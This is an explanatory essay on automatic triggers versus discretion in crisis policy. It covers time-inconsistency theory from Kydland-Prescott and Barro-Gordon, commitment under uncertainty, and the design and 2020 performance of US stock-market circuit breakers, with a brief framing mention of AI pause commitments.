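# Automatic triggers versus discretion in financial crisis policy, and what they imply for committing in advance to act on AI

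## Why governments bind themselves in advance, and what an automatic trigger is

An automatic trigger is a rule that starts a specified action when a quantity crosses a specified threshold. Governments and financial authorities use such rules to prepare for crises. For example, stock exchanges halt trading when share prices fall by a set percentage, and American bank supervisors must step in when a bank's capital drops below a legal minimum. Some AI companies have similarly promised to stop or slow their work if a model reaches a set level of capability. The alternative to a trigger is discretion, which means deciding what to do at the time, without being bound by an earlier rule.

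Economists have argued about rules and discretion in monetary policy since at least 1936, when Henry Simons published an article favoring fixed rules over delegating power to officials (Plosser 2016, *Commitment, Rules, and Discretion*). For the next forty years, the case for rules rested largely on the limits of officials' knowledge. Milton Friedman held that central bankers had imperfect information and imperfect tools, so even well-meant attempts to steady the economy could make it less stable (Buol and Vaughan 2003, *Rules vs. Discretion*). In his view, a rule for the yearly growth of the money supply would at least stop them from doing harm.

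That case weakens as officials learn more. It also left an objection unanswered, which Fischer (1988) describes. An official with discretion could always adopt any good policy that a rule would prescribe, so discretion seemed never worse than a rule and sometimes better. Kydland and Prescott (1977) showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* that this is wrong when people act today on what they expect the government to do tomorrow. A government that can bind itself can then achieve results that a government without that ability cannot, even if it decides well on each occasion.

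### The parts of a trigger

A trigger has an indicator, a threshold, an action, and usually some provision for an override. Buol and Vaughan, writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, use a bank-closure rule as one of their examples. A bank's capital is the owners' stake, which absorbs losses before depositors and other lenders lose anything. If the law requires supervisors to act whenever a bank's capital falls below 5 percent of its assets, the ratio of capital to assets is the indicator and 5 percent is the threshold. The action might be closure or something milder, such as a ban on dividends. The legislature could leave out an override, or let a minister suspend the closure if she publicly explains why.

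Each part can go wrong on its own. An indicator can lag. A bank that values its own loans generously, for example, will report healthy capital for some time after its borrowers have stopped paying. A threshold can sit so close to normal conditions that the trigger fires when there is no crisis (a false alarm), or so far from them that it fails to fire when there is one (a missed alarm). The action can be too small to help, or so drastic that officials look for any way around it. The override is the hardest part to get right, since an easy one leaves the decision to officials' discretion, while the lack of one can oblige them to do something that everyone at the time can see is harmful. The usual compromise is an escape clause, written into the rule itself, that specifies when officials may set the rule aside or a penalty they must accept for doing so.

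It also matters who measures the quantity that sets off a trigger. Anyone can look up a share index, but a bank's capital ratio is calculated from its own accounts. Lengwiler and Orphanides (1999), in *Optimal Discretion*, count a policy as a rule only if the public can verify it, because otherwise nobody could tell whether the policymaker was following it. By that standard, a threshold hardly counts as a trigger if it is set on a confidential measure that only the body that would have to act can see.

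Many arrangements fall between a rigid rule and a wholly free decision. For flood relief, another of Buol and Vaughan's examples, the most rigid rule is never to give any. A rule can also respond to events in a way that everyone knows beforehand, for instance by limiting relief to 10 percent of the property's value before the flood. Triggers are rules of this responsive kind. Sunstein (2023), in *Second-Order Decisions*, a legal scholar's catalogue of ways to avoid deciding on the spot, adds looser arrangements. These include a presumption, which holds unless someone shows good reason against it; a standard, such as a ban on "excessive" speed instead of a limit of 55 miles an hour; and handing the decision to somebody else.

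Under guided discretion, which falls in the middle of this range, a formula recommends an action but officials may depart from it. Plosser, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, proposed a version of this for American interest rates. The central bank's staff already calculated what several well-known formulas would imply, and he wanted the rate-setting committee to publish those results and explain any decision that differed from them. Plosser called discretion "not a strategy but the absence of a strategy", though some of his fellow policymakers saw no disadvantage in keeping every option open.

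### What a false alarm costs

Sunstein advises choosing among these arrangements by minimizing the combined burden of making decisions and harm from mistakes, though he warns that no simple scale measures both. A firm rule takes a lot of thought in advance and very little when it is applied. The harm from mistakes is easier to quantify than the burden of making decisions.

Suppose a crisis has a 5 percent chance of happening in any given year, and a warning signal fires in 80 percent of crisis years and 10 percent of quiet ones. Over 1,000 years, there would be 50 crises, and the signal would fire in 40 of them. It would also fire in 95 of the 950 quiet years. Although the signal catches most crises, only 40 of its 135 warnings, or about 30 percent, would be correct, because quiet years are so much more common.

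Whether to act on the signal anyway depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Acting on every signal prevents 40 crises but means acting needlessly 95 times. This is worthwhile if acting on a false alarm does less than 40/95, or about 0.42, times as much harm as a missed crisis. That figure assumes that timely action prevents the whole loss. If it prevents only half, the cut-off falls to 0.21. So a signal that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if the action does little harm compared with a crisis.

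Suppose officials raise the threshold, and the signal fires in 60 percent of crises and 3 percent of quiet years. Over the same period, it gives 30 correct alarms and 28 or 29 false ones, so a signal now means a crisis about half the time, but it misses 20 crises instead of 10. The looser threshold catches 10 more crises but gives some 66 more false alarms, so it is better only if a false alarm does less than about 0.15 times as much harm as a missed crisis. If the real figure is 0.3, the loose signal passes the 0.42 test, and acting on it is better than ignoring it, but the strict signal is better still, which the test alone doesn't show.

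Triggers are harder to design for rarer crises. If the yearly chance of a crisis is 1 percent instead of 5, a crisis follows the original signal only 7 or 8 percent of the time, and the cut-off falls to 0.08. Anyone designing a trigger for an event that has never happened has to guess all three starting figures.

This arithmetic does not by itself favour a rule over discretion. An official who reads the same signal and then decides freely faces the same odds, and may also have other useful information. But the arithmetic is based on a fixed frequency of crises. Banks, traders and borrowers change their behaviour once they can guess what officials will do, and that changes how often crises happen.

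### Why a good plan can stop being good

Kydland and Prescott's simplest example is a flood plain. Society would be best off if nobody built houses there, but once enough houses are built, the government's best course is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. Announcing that it will build no levees is the right policy, since people who believed it would live elsewhere. But people can see that the government will have good reason to protect the houses once they are there, so they don't believe the announcement and they build. Buol and Vaughan give the same example with disaster relief in place of levees. Officials promise not to pay compensation, but they pay it after a flood has been shown on television.

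This problem is called time inconsistency, in which a plan is the planner's best choice when announced but no longer is when the time comes to carry it out. Patents raise the same problem. Once a firm has invented a product, the public gains if everyone may copy it, so a government deciding case by case would always allow copying. Firms would foresee this and invent less. Kydland and Prescott observe that hardly anyone takes the case-by-case approach to patents seriously. People instead argue about the rule itself, namely how long a patent should last.

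The general version needs only two periods. Let the government choose g₁ and then g₂, let the public choose x₁ and then x₂, and let S(x₁, x₂, g₁, g₂) measure how well off society is. The public looks ahead, so its first choice depends on both government decisions: x₁ = X₁(g₁, g₂). Its second choice is x₂ = X₂(x₁, g₁, g₂). An official who waits until the second period takes x₁ as a fact and sets g₂ so that

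∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂g₂ + ∂S/∂g₂ = 0.

A planner who could fix g₂ at the start would add one more term to the left-hand side before setting the sum to zero:

∂X₁/∂g₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁).

The added term is the effect of the expected policy on what people did earlier. In the flood plain example, x₁ is the number of houses and g₂ is the levee. An official who decides after the houses are built does not take into account that people built some of them because they expected a levee. The two conditions agree only if expectations do not affect x₁, or if changes in x₁ make no difference to society. Otherwise, the policy that seems best when the official decides is not the best one for the whole period.

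The problem arises even when officials know what their policies will do, share society's goals, and consider the whole future. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, stresses that it arises even in a society of identical households, where there is no conflict between social groups. The argument does require that people's forecasts of policy bear some relation to what officials will really do, but the forecasts can be quite poor.

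It also requires that the government has no other way to control the earlier behaviour. If a law banned building on the flood plain, it would hardly matter that nobody believes what the government says about levees. Limits on the risks that banks may take work similarly in finance, so direct regulation of the behaviour is always an alternative to a self-binding rule.

### Inflation, in numbers

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, turned the idea into a model small enough to solve by hand. Officials choose the rate of inflation, π, after the public has formed an expectation of it, πe. Society's loss in each period is

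loss = aπ²/2 − b(π − πe).

Each further rise in inflation does more harm than the last, and the number *a* measures how much harm. The number *b* measures the benefit of surprise inflation. When prices rise faster than people expected, employment goes up for a while and the real value of the government's debt falls. Barro and Gordon estimated that each extra 1 percent of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the American government in 1981.

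An official with discretion takes expected inflation, πe, as given. One more point of inflation adds aπ in harm and b in benefit, so the official raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = b/a. With a = 1 and b = 4, that is 4 percent, whatever the public expects. The public can work this out and expects 4 percent, so inflation is still 4 percent but no longer a surprise. The loss is 4²/2 = 8. If a binding rule sets inflation at zero and people believe it, the loss is 0.

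| What officials do | Inflation the public expects | Actual inflation | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide freely, as everyone knows they will | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Keep a rule that people believe | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break a rule that people believe | 0 | 4 | −8 |
| Deliver zero inflation when nobody believes they will | 4 | 0 | 16 |

Breaking a believed promise gives a loss of 8 − 16 = −8, the best result in the table. Barro and Gordon call the 8-point difference between keeping the rule and breaking it the temptation. The whole public gains, not just officials, so an official who gives in is doing what people would want that year. By the same formula, the bottom row shows that zero inflation in a country that expected 4 percent means a recession and a loss twice as large as from going along with the expectation. This is why a conscientious official cannot just keep inflation at zero and wait for people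 to notice.

Reputation can sometimes substitute for a binding law. In Barro and Gordon's version, if a government breaks its word, people expect the discretionary 4 percent inflation for one period and then trust it again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains 8 now and loses 8 in the next period. Officials give less weight to the later loss, so they would cheat. The public knows this, so the promise fails, but a less ambitious one can hold. If q is the value today of one unit due next period, the lowest inflation that reputation can support is (b/a)(1 − q)/(1 + q). For q = 0.9 this is about 0.2 percent, with a loss of 0.02. For q = 0.5 it is 1.3 percent, with a loss of 0.9.

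These results depend heavily on how long people distrust officials after a broken promise. If distrust lasted two periods, the penalty at q = 0.9 would be 8 × (0.9 + 0.81), or about 13.7, and the promise of zero would hold after all. Barro and Gordon admit that they have no satisfactory way to determine the length of the punishment. Their argument also requires a relationship with no known last date, because officials in a final period would have no reputation left to protect.

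Barro and Gordon's most uncomfortable finding for crisis policy is that a government's reputation is least able to hold it to a promise in an emergency. The benefit of surprise inflation, b, is high in recessions and wars. Suppose it jumps from 4 to 8 for a single period, after people have formed their expectations. Breaking the zero-inflation promise then gains 32, while the penalty in the ordinary period that follows is still 8. Barro and Gordon propose a rule that lets inflation run above the average when b is high. To earn the credibility for this, officials must push inflation below the average when b is low, even if that causes a mild recession.

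### Promises not to rescue

Bank rescues raise the same difficulty. *Time Consistency*, an introduction to the subject from Money and Banking, lists bank safety regulation as a leading application, alongside monetary and tax policy. A government wants banks and their lenders to believe that it will let a reckless bank fail. Lenders who believe this charge risky banks more, which gives banks a reason to be careful. But once a large bank is failing, it is too late to deter its recklessness, and the government has to choose between a rescue and a possible panic.

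Invented figures can illustrate the conflict. Suppose the bank's collapse would cost the public 30 and a rescue would cost 10. If everyone believes no rescue will come, the bank has a 2 percent chance of failing each year, so the expected cost is 0.6 a year. If everyone expects a rescue, the bank takes more risk and the chance rises to 8 percent, so the expected cost is 0.8 a year. Refusing rescues is therefore cheaper on average, but whenever the bank fails, a rescue saves the public 20.

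But if the 2 percent rises to 3 percent, refusal costs 0.9 a year and becomes the worse policy. The case for a no-rescue rule therefore depends on how much the threat of refusal changes banks' behavior. It is weak where most failures come from shocks that banks could not have avoided by taking more care.

Bank supervisors face the same problem on a smaller scale when they decide whether to close a weak bank before it collapses. Supervisors with full discretion might announce that they will close any bank whose capital falls below 5 percent of assets. But when a bank reaches 4 percent, keeping it open avoids the expense of liquidating it, and bankers who expect this leniency will let their capital run down. Buol and Vaughan argue that a trigger forcing supervisors to act would push bankers to keep more capital. They add that supervisors might handle troubled banks case by case without weakening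 incentives if they have enough money and protection from politics to be credible.

### The case for flexibility

Haubrich and Ritter's *Commitment as Irreversible Investment* (1992) argues that no government can write a rule that covers every contingency, though the theoretical argument for rules tends to assume one. Governments must therefore choose between discretion and a fairly simple, imperfect rule, which will sometimes prescribe the wrong action and leave officials regretting that they adopted it.

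*Dynamic Commitment and Incomplete Policy Rules* (1995), a later paper by the same economists, Haubrich and Ritter, makes it possible to measure the regret. In their model, a random shock hits the economy each year. A simple rule keeps inflation at zero whatever the shock, while discretion lets inflation absorb part of it but leads to higher inflation on average. With the values they choose, their formulas give a loss of 1.0 under the rule and 1.5 under discretion in a year with no shock. In a year with a shock three times the typical size, the loss is 2.5 lower under discretion. Averaged over all years, the rule does slightly better, with a loss of about 2.0 against 2.2. A government could therefore have the right rule and still face a year in which it would strongly prefer to abandon it.

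Some central bankers doubt that the temptation exists. Alan Blinder, a former vice-chairman of the Federal Reserve, wrote of his time there that "I never once witnessed nor experienced this temptation" (quoted in Lengwiler and Orphanides). If he is right, the b in Barro and Gordon's formula is close to zero for a modern central bank, and so is the loss from discretion.

Lengwiler and Orphanides respond to the objection with a model in which the central bank wants stable prices and normal output, and has no wish to surprise anyone. Under discretion, the bank can use private information about demand that arrives after the public has formed its expectations. A rule gives up that information, and the loss is the same at any level of inflation. But a rule also lowers expected inflation, which helps more the higher inflation already is. So the central bank should adopt a rule only when inflation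 is above a certain threshold, which is lower if people doubt the bank's determination. The result depends on inflation being partly sticky, so that bringing it down hurts. It fits the pattern the two economists set out to explain, in which policymakers accept rules when inflation is high or their credibility is poor, and otherwise avoid them.

Choosing the right official and leaving the decisions to that person can also provide some of the benefits of both. In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) showed that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does. In the Barro-Gordon example, an official whose own value of a was 4 would choose inflation of 1 percent, and society's loss would fall from 8 to 0.5. A more hawkish official is always better in that example. But Rogoff's model also includes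 supply shocks, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil, and a very hawkish official responds to a large one by letting employment fall to hold down inflation. The ideal appointee therefore puts a large but finite weight on inflation.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts*, a reply to Rogoff, proposes giving the central bank a lower inflation target instead of appointing a hawkish official to run it. In the example, discretion overshoots the target by 4 points, so a central bank with ordinary preferences and a target of minus 4 percent would end up with zero inflation, without distorting its response to shocks. This holds as long as unemployment in one year does not carry over into the next.

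Whichever kind of official the government appoints, it must also promise not to interfere, and it could break that promise like any other. *Rule versus Discretion* (Montagnes and Wolton, 2017) examines this problem in the regulation of new industries, where a firm has to sink money into a market before anyone knows how much harm its product does. A fair-minded regulator who judges each case on its merits will be strict if the harm proves large, but cannot offset that strictness if the harm proves small, because regulation cannot go below zero. A fixed, moderate rule can therefore attract more investment when firms are unsure whether they will be regulated at all. When firms know that regulation is coming and are unsure only how heavy it will be, discretion can be better both for investment and for controlling the harm. A regulator biased towards business generally does even better than the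 rule, but only if the government cannot easily replace him once the firm has invested.

In Susanne Lohmann's 1992 model of central banking, a government appoints a hawkish central banker and keeps the right to overrule him, but takes a loss if it does. In ordinary years the loss would exceed anything the government could gain, so the banker has his way. In an extreme shock, the banker knows the government would accept the loss, so he gives way first, and the override changes policy without the government using it. For this to work, the loss has to be substantial and both sides have to know roughly how large it is. If it is too small, the government interferes in every recession, and if it is too large, the arrangement amounts to a hawkish banker with no override.

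How much a government would lose by breaking a rule also affects whether it adopts the rule. In *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992) argue that the more strongly a country commits to fixing the value of its currency, the more damaging it is to abandon that commitment, and that this is a key reason policymakers hold back from strong commitments.

Haubrich and Ritter argue that waiting to commit to a rule can be the right decision even when a rule is better than permanent discretion. They compare commitment to an irreversible investment, such as building a factory. A firm that is unsure of future demand may do well to wait, because it can still build later but cannot undo the investment once it has built.

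In their example, a bank regulator faces two periods, each equally likely to be good or bad. In a good period, being tough and refusing bailouts yields 6.2, while being weak yields 4.2. In a bad period, refusing a bailout would set off a panic, so being tough yields 0, while being weak still yields 4.2. A regulator who commits to toughness in the first period has to stay tough in the second. If the first period is good, committing yields 6.2 now and an average of 3.1 later, or 9.3 in total, compared with 8.4 for being weak in both periods. But a regulator who is weak in the first period can still choose in the second, and will be tough if it is good and weak if it is bad. That yields 4.2 now and an average of 5.2 later, or 9.4 in total, slightly more than committing.

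A higher payoff in a good second period would not change this comparison, because the regulator can be tough then whether or not it has committed. Only the damage in a bad second period matters, which Haubrich and Ritter call the bad news principle. This principle supports escape clauses even if the regulator has no wish to be lenient to banks. If a clause raised the payoff of toughness in the bad period from 0 to 1, commitment would yield 9.8 and the regulator should commit at once.

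The example has a serious gap, though. Haubrich and Ritter acknowledge that it leaves out any explicit choice by the banks. The payoffs stay the same whatever the banks expect, so they don't include the extra risk a bank takes on while the regulator's response is uncertain. That extra risk is the main reason to commit. The figures show that waiting can have value, but not whether that value exceeds the value of the deterrence lost by waiting.

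Their later model of monetary policy lets people's expectations respond, and waiting still has value. Judged one year at a time, discretion beats the simple rule when the shock is larger than about 1.22. When officials also consider that they could commit next year instead, they prefer discretion whenever the shock exceeds 1.02, which happens in about 30 percent of years. The chance that they go five years without adopting the rule is only a quarter of 1 percent, but this assumes that each year's shock is independent of the last, which isn't true of recessions. More uncertainty makes delay more likely, and a 10 percent higher variance more than doubles the chance of going five years without the rule.

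Haubrich and Ritter then let governments reverse a commitment but lose something by doing so, and the option to wait now also favours rules. Officials already under a rule can drop it later, so they will keep it through some bad years that, taken alone, would justify dropping it. Waiting favours whichever arrangement is already in force, and more strongly as uncertainty grows. Even if two governments face the same economy and want the same things, the one without a trigger will tend to put off adopting one, and the one with a trigger will be slow to repeal it.

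## Market-wide trading halts in the United States since 1987

American stock exchanges adopted their first market-wide trigger after the crash of October 19, 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, lost 22.6 percent of its value, a larger one-day fall than any in 1929. A presidential commission led by Nicholas Brady partly blamed a strategy called portfolio insurance. As Kodres explains in *Are Circuit Breakers Doing Their Job?*, investors who used it had to sell more and more stock-index futures (contracts on the later value of an index) as share prices fell. The commission thought this selling had sped up the crash, though later studies have questioned how much it mattered.

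The Brady report of January 1988 also pointed out that the disorder had itself halted parts of the market. It argued that planning coordinated halts would be better for exchanges than waiting for "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure". The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), which the exchanges wrote for their regulator, traces the American rule to this argument.

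Brady's case for a trigger depends on speed and coordination, while Kydland and Prescott's depends on the temptation to break a promise. Several exchanges have to take the same action within minutes, and if only the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) stopped trading, sellers would move to the futures market in Chicago. According to Kodres, the commission saw that both markets would have to halt together. This took some negotiating, because the stock exchanges had no limits and the futures exchanges had price limits, which forbid trades beyond a certain price but leave the market open.

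Halts were meant to calm traders and keep prices from overshooting, not to turn a falling market around. A pause also gives back offices time to process trades, and lets the clearing house, which guarantees payment on futures, check that its members can cover their losses. Kodres considers this a good reason to keep halts even if they do not reduce volatility, because traders who suspect that their orders are not going through will panic more.

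### Thresholds that went out of date

The 1988 rule stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points from the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. These were then falls of about 12 and 19 percent, but as share prices rose through the 1990s, the same drops in points became smaller percentages. In January 1997 the exchanges raised the thresholds to 350 and 550 points, or about 5.4 and 8.5 percent. By that October, 350 points was only 4.5 percent, and the original 250 would have been about 3.2 percent.

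| Rule | Index | Thresholds | Length of halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Dow | 250 and 400 points | 1 hour; 2 hours |
| July 1996 | Dow | 250 and 400 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| January 1997 | Dow | 350 and 550 points | 30 minutes; 1 hour |
| April 1998 | Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | 1 hour; 2 hours; rest of the day (the 10% and 20% rules changed late in the day) |
| 2012 | S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | 15 minutes; 15 minutes; rest of the day |

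A fall in the Dow first triggered a halt on October 27, 1997. The index was down 350 points at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped until 3:06. The Dow then fell another 200 points, which triggered a second halt at 3:30. Because less than an hour of trading remained, that halt closed the market for the day, with the Dow down 7.2 percent.

Almost everyone regarded this as a false alarm. Staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, found that the Dow had fallen at least 4.54 percent on 11 earlier days since 1945. They also saw little sign that buyers had run out, and thought exchanges should halt trading only when a fall was abrupt and large enough to make that likely. The first halt may even have made things worse by giving traders a reason to sell as soon as they could, because the second threshold was close to the first and reaching it would shut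 the market until the next day.

In April 1998 the exchanges switched to percentages and set the first threshold at 10 percent. They still converted the percentages into points, but recalculated the points every quarter from the Dow's average close in the previous month.

The flash crash of May 6, 2010, tested the 1998 rule. The Dow dropped about 9 percent between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. and rebounded within minutes. About 14 percent of securities fell more than 10 percent from their 2:40 price, and some traded for a penny. The Dow never reached the 10 percent threshold, so it did not trigger a market-wide halt. Even a 10 percent fall would not have triggered one, because after 2:30 the rule's only market-wide halt was closure for the rest of the day, which required a fall of 20 percent or more.

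Connault (2020), a researcher at the stock exchange IEX, reports a consensus that a market-wide halt would have been better. However, the market recovered in less time than the shortest halt under the 1998 rule would have lasted. At about 2:45, around the time the fall ended, an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME) paused the main S&P 500 futures contract for five seconds. The episode therefore supports quick, narrow pauses at least as well as it supports a lower market-wide threshold.

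Regulators introduced Limit Up-Limit Down, which pauses trading in an individual stock when its price moves outside a band. For the whole market, the SEC approved a new rule in 2012 with a first threshold of 7 percent. The Working Group describes this as in effect splitting the difference between the 4.5 percent threshold that was too low in 1997 and the 10 percent threshold that was too high in 2010. Regulators thus based the 7 percent figure on two bad experiences rather than on a calculation of when buyers run out.

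### How the present rule works

The 2012 rule is still in force. It uses the S&P 500, which tracks 500 large companies and is therefore a broader measure than the Dow. It works as follows.

1. At 7:00 and again at 8:00 a.m., a central data system calculates the day's three thresholds from the index's value at 4:00 p.m. on the previous trading day.
2. From 9:30 a.m., when the market opens, the system receives a new value of the index every second.
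3. If the index is down 7 percent, the system sends a breach message to the exchanges. Every stock has a primary exchange, on which the company has its listing. That exchange stops trading and sends out a halt message for each of its stocks, and the other exchanges then stop too.
4. For 15 minutes, traders can generally still enter and cancel orders, but no exchange matches them.
5. The primary exchange reopens each stock with an auction, and the other exchanges resume trading in that stock afterwards.

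A fall of 13 percent sets off the same sequence. Each of these 15-minute halts can happen only once a day, and only before 3:25 p.m. If the fall reaches 7 percent at 3:24, trading stops until 3:39, but if it gets there at 3:25, trading continues. A fall of 20 percent at any time closes the market for the rest of the day.

In this sequence, no official decides whether to halt the stock market. The weakest step in 2020 was the futures halt, which CME staff imposed manually after hearing about the breach on a conference call with the other exchanges.

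The reopening auction exists because orders pile up during the halt. An exchange normally matches orders as soon as their prices meet, so the highest price any buyer offers stays below the lowest any seller will accept. During a halt the exchange can't match orders, and the two sides overlap. Connault's example is a fund that tracks the Nasdaq-100 index, just before it reopened on March 9, 2020. The highest buying price was $205 and the lowest selling price was $187. Buy orders above $193 and sell orders below it each totaled about 25,000 shares, so an auction near $193 could match the two sides at a single price.

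Connault found that during a halt the public data feed carries almost no updates, while the exchanges' proprietary feeds carry nearly their usual detail. Traders without the proprietary feeds therefore see little of what is happening, although the 1988 rule was meant to give all traders a reasonable chance to learn about big price moves and respond. He also doubts that 15 minutes is the right length for modern markets, since computers don't need that long to run an auction, though he saw batches of cancelled orders that might have come from humans intervening.

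November 5, 2026 makes a convenient worked example. The S&P 500 had closed the day before at 7,688.62, according to finanzen.at's *The S&P 500 Just Fell More Than 4% in a Day* (2026). The thresholds for the day were therefore:

- 7,688.62 × 0.93 = about 7,150 for the 7 percent halt
- 7,688.62 × 0.87 = about 6,689 for the 13 percent halt
- 7,688.62 × 0.80 = about 6,151 for closure

Shares then fell sharply. *Stocks plunge as Dem midterm sweep fuels AI regulatory concerns* (Compton, 2026) linked the drop to the Democrats' victories in the midterm elections. CNA's *Brutal sell-off for AI stocks sends Wall Street reeling* (2026) reports that the S&P 500 closed at 7,353.73, down 334.89 points or 4.4 percent. That was about 203 points above the first threshold, and the fall did not trigger a market-wide halt. The chipmaker AMD lost 17.3 percent and the Nasdaq composite index 5.5 percent, but those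 losses count toward the market-wide rule only through their effect on the S&P 500.

The Dow fell 1,833 points on the same day, which was only 3.4 percent. The January 1997 rule would have stopped trading after a fall of 350 points, which by November 2026 was less than 0.7 percent of the index. The exchanges gave up thresholds in points because a fixed number of points becomes a smaller percentage of the index as the index rises.

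### Four halts in nine days

The 2012 rule went unused for almost eight years, then halted trading four times between March 9 and March 18, 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread. The 7 percent threshold triggered all four halts.

| Date (March 2020) | Halt began | Reopening began | Lowest point of the day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | 9:49:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| Thursday 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | 9:50:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
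| Monday 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | 9:45:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12% |
| Wednesday 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | 1:11:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

On March 16 the index crossed the threshold one second after the market opened. The Federal Reserve had cut interest rates almost to zero the day before, and futures had fallen to their limit overnight. Most S&P 500 stocks hadn't yet had their opening auction when the halt began, so they opened in the auction after it. The market recovered somewhat during the day, then fell again in the last 35 minutes after President Trump said that the virus might not be under control until July or August. The index came within a percentage point of the 13 percent threshold.

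On March 9 the halt came a little over four minutes late because the S&P 500 was slow to reflect the fall in prices. The index uses a stock's price from the previous day until the stock first trades in regular hours, and some NYSE stocks open late because the exchange's opening process is partly manual. Connault compared the index with a large fund that holds the same shares. The fund was already down 7 percent at about 9:10, in trading before the official open. At 9:30:01 the index was down only 3.6 percent, although he estimates that its shares were worth at least 7 percent less than at Friday's close. Two seconds later every Nasdaq-listed stock in the index had traded, but only 200 of the 369 listed on the NYSE had. The index did not catch up until 9:34:13.

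Basing the trigger on the fund or on futures would remove the delay, but the price of a single product can jump when the rest of the market does not. On December 21, 2020, a burst of orders sent the fund from about $365 to $378.46 and back to $367.50 in less than a second. The Working Group preferred the index for this reason. A four-minute lag matters less for a 15-minute halt than it would for a five-second one, and a false alarm would stop the whole market.

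The reviewers also considered limiting the trigger just after the open, for example by starting it at 9:45 or using a higher threshold for the first 15 minutes. After March 9, some members of an earlier task force on the rule doubted that such early halts made sense, but they changed their minds as more halts followed and traders got used to them. The reviewers kept the rule as it was, partly because the first minutes are often the most volatile and partly because everybody now understood it. The second reason is an argument for keeping a trigger simple even where a more complicated one might fit the circumstances better.

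### Did the halts calm the market?

The SEC asked for a study of the halts in September 2020, and the exchanges delivered it in March 2021. The Working Group's members represented the exchanges and FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, with advisers from BlackRock, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading, Jane Street, Morgan Stanley and Virtu Financial. The people judging the halts therefore came from organizations that ran them or traded through them. They knew well how the halts worked, but they had little reason to conclude that their own rule had failed.

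Their evidence that the halts worked mechanically is strong. All of the more than 9,000 stocks stopped trading promptly, and every stock in the S&P 500 reopened within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Options exchanges let through about 5,000 trades after the halts had begun, but later cancelled them. About 4,400 futures contracts also changed hands in the minute or so that CME staff took to stop futures trading, and those trades were not cancelled.

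The Working Group assessed liquidity, meaning how easily people can trade without moving the price, by comparing the sizes of auctions. The reopening auctions were smaller than a normal opening auction. But many stocks had already had one auction that morning, and on the three days with early halts the two together were about as large as a typical opening auction in January 2020. The halts therefore don't seem to have driven traders away. However, the five most active firms accounted for a larger share of the reopening auctions than of the opening ones, so a good reopening may depend on a few large firms taking part.

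The evidence that the halts reduced volatility is weaker. The study measured how much the midpoint between the best buying and selling prices moved from one second to the next. These movements were unusually large on the four days and shrank soon after trading resumed. In the detailed results, they settled near the level of other turbulent days between late February and May 2020, and only exchange-traded products, such as index funds, returned close to January's level. The study's conclusion nevertheless reports a return to January's level for the market in general.

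The bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't show how March 9 would have gone without a halt. It compares the halt days with a calm month and with volatile days on which the market fell less. Three of the four halts came within six minutes of the open, which is often the most volatile part of the day, as the reviewers noted when they defended early halts. Some of the calm that followed would probably have come anyway.

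March 18 is the most informative case because the halt came in the middle of the day after a gradual decline. In the minutes before it, the number of shares available at the best prices was close to January levels for most groups of stocks. After 1997, SEC staff had set the standard that halts are for moments when the market is in danger of running out of buyers. By that standard, this halt looks closer to a false alarm than the other three. But stocks also reopened fastest after this halt, so it may have done little harm.

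Researchers can try to supply the missing comparison with *difference-in-differences*, which takes the change in a group that an event affected and subtracts the change over the same period in a group that it didn't. If volatility rose by 5 units in the first group and by 3 in the second, the estimated effect of the event is 2. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* applies this method to trade-by-trade data from the four halts. Immediately after trading resumed, the halts raised volatility and widened the gap between buying and selling prices, which is a cost to anyone who trades. But they also increased trading volume, and in particular brought in buyers for the stocks that had fallen most.

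The study concludes that halts help to stabilize the market despite making conditions worse at first. Its weak point is the comparison group. A market-wide halt stops every American stock at once, so there were no unaffected stocks on the same exchanges to compare against, and any substitute may have differed in other ways during such an unusual month. Still, the result on buyers matches one of the original hopes for halts, that a pause would attract people willing to buy at the lower price. The result on volatility, at least for the first minutes, is harder to reconcile with the exchanges' claim that halts calm the market.

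The SEC was more cautious than the exchanges. In its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022), it accepted that the halts had worked as designed and had not appeared to harm the market, but it called the evidence that they calmed volatility "not conclusive". It still made the rule permanent, which is defensible if a halt does little harm. How much harm 15 minutes without trading does depends on who needed to sell during that time, which none of these studies measured.

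The thresholds did not change. In 2016, an advisory subcommittee had suggested going back to 10 percent because it was concerned about a magnet effect, in which traders rush to sell before an expected halt. The Working Group saw no evidence of this effect at 7 or 13 percent. It also noted that from 1962 until its report, the S&P 500 had been 7 percent or more below the previous close on only 16 days, including the four in March 2020.

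### Repairs, and the years since

The most useful change was to the rules for futures. Before March 2020, overnight futures on the S&P 500 could fall no more than 5 percent, while a halt in stock trading required a 7 percent fall. Futures hit their limit before each of the three early halts, so traders knew that shares would open at least 5 percent down, but not whether they would open 7 percent down and halt at once. In October 2020 CME widened the overnight limit to 7 percent. It also began reopening stock-index futures 10 minutes into a halt, five minutes before stocks, so that traders have a current price when the auctions start.

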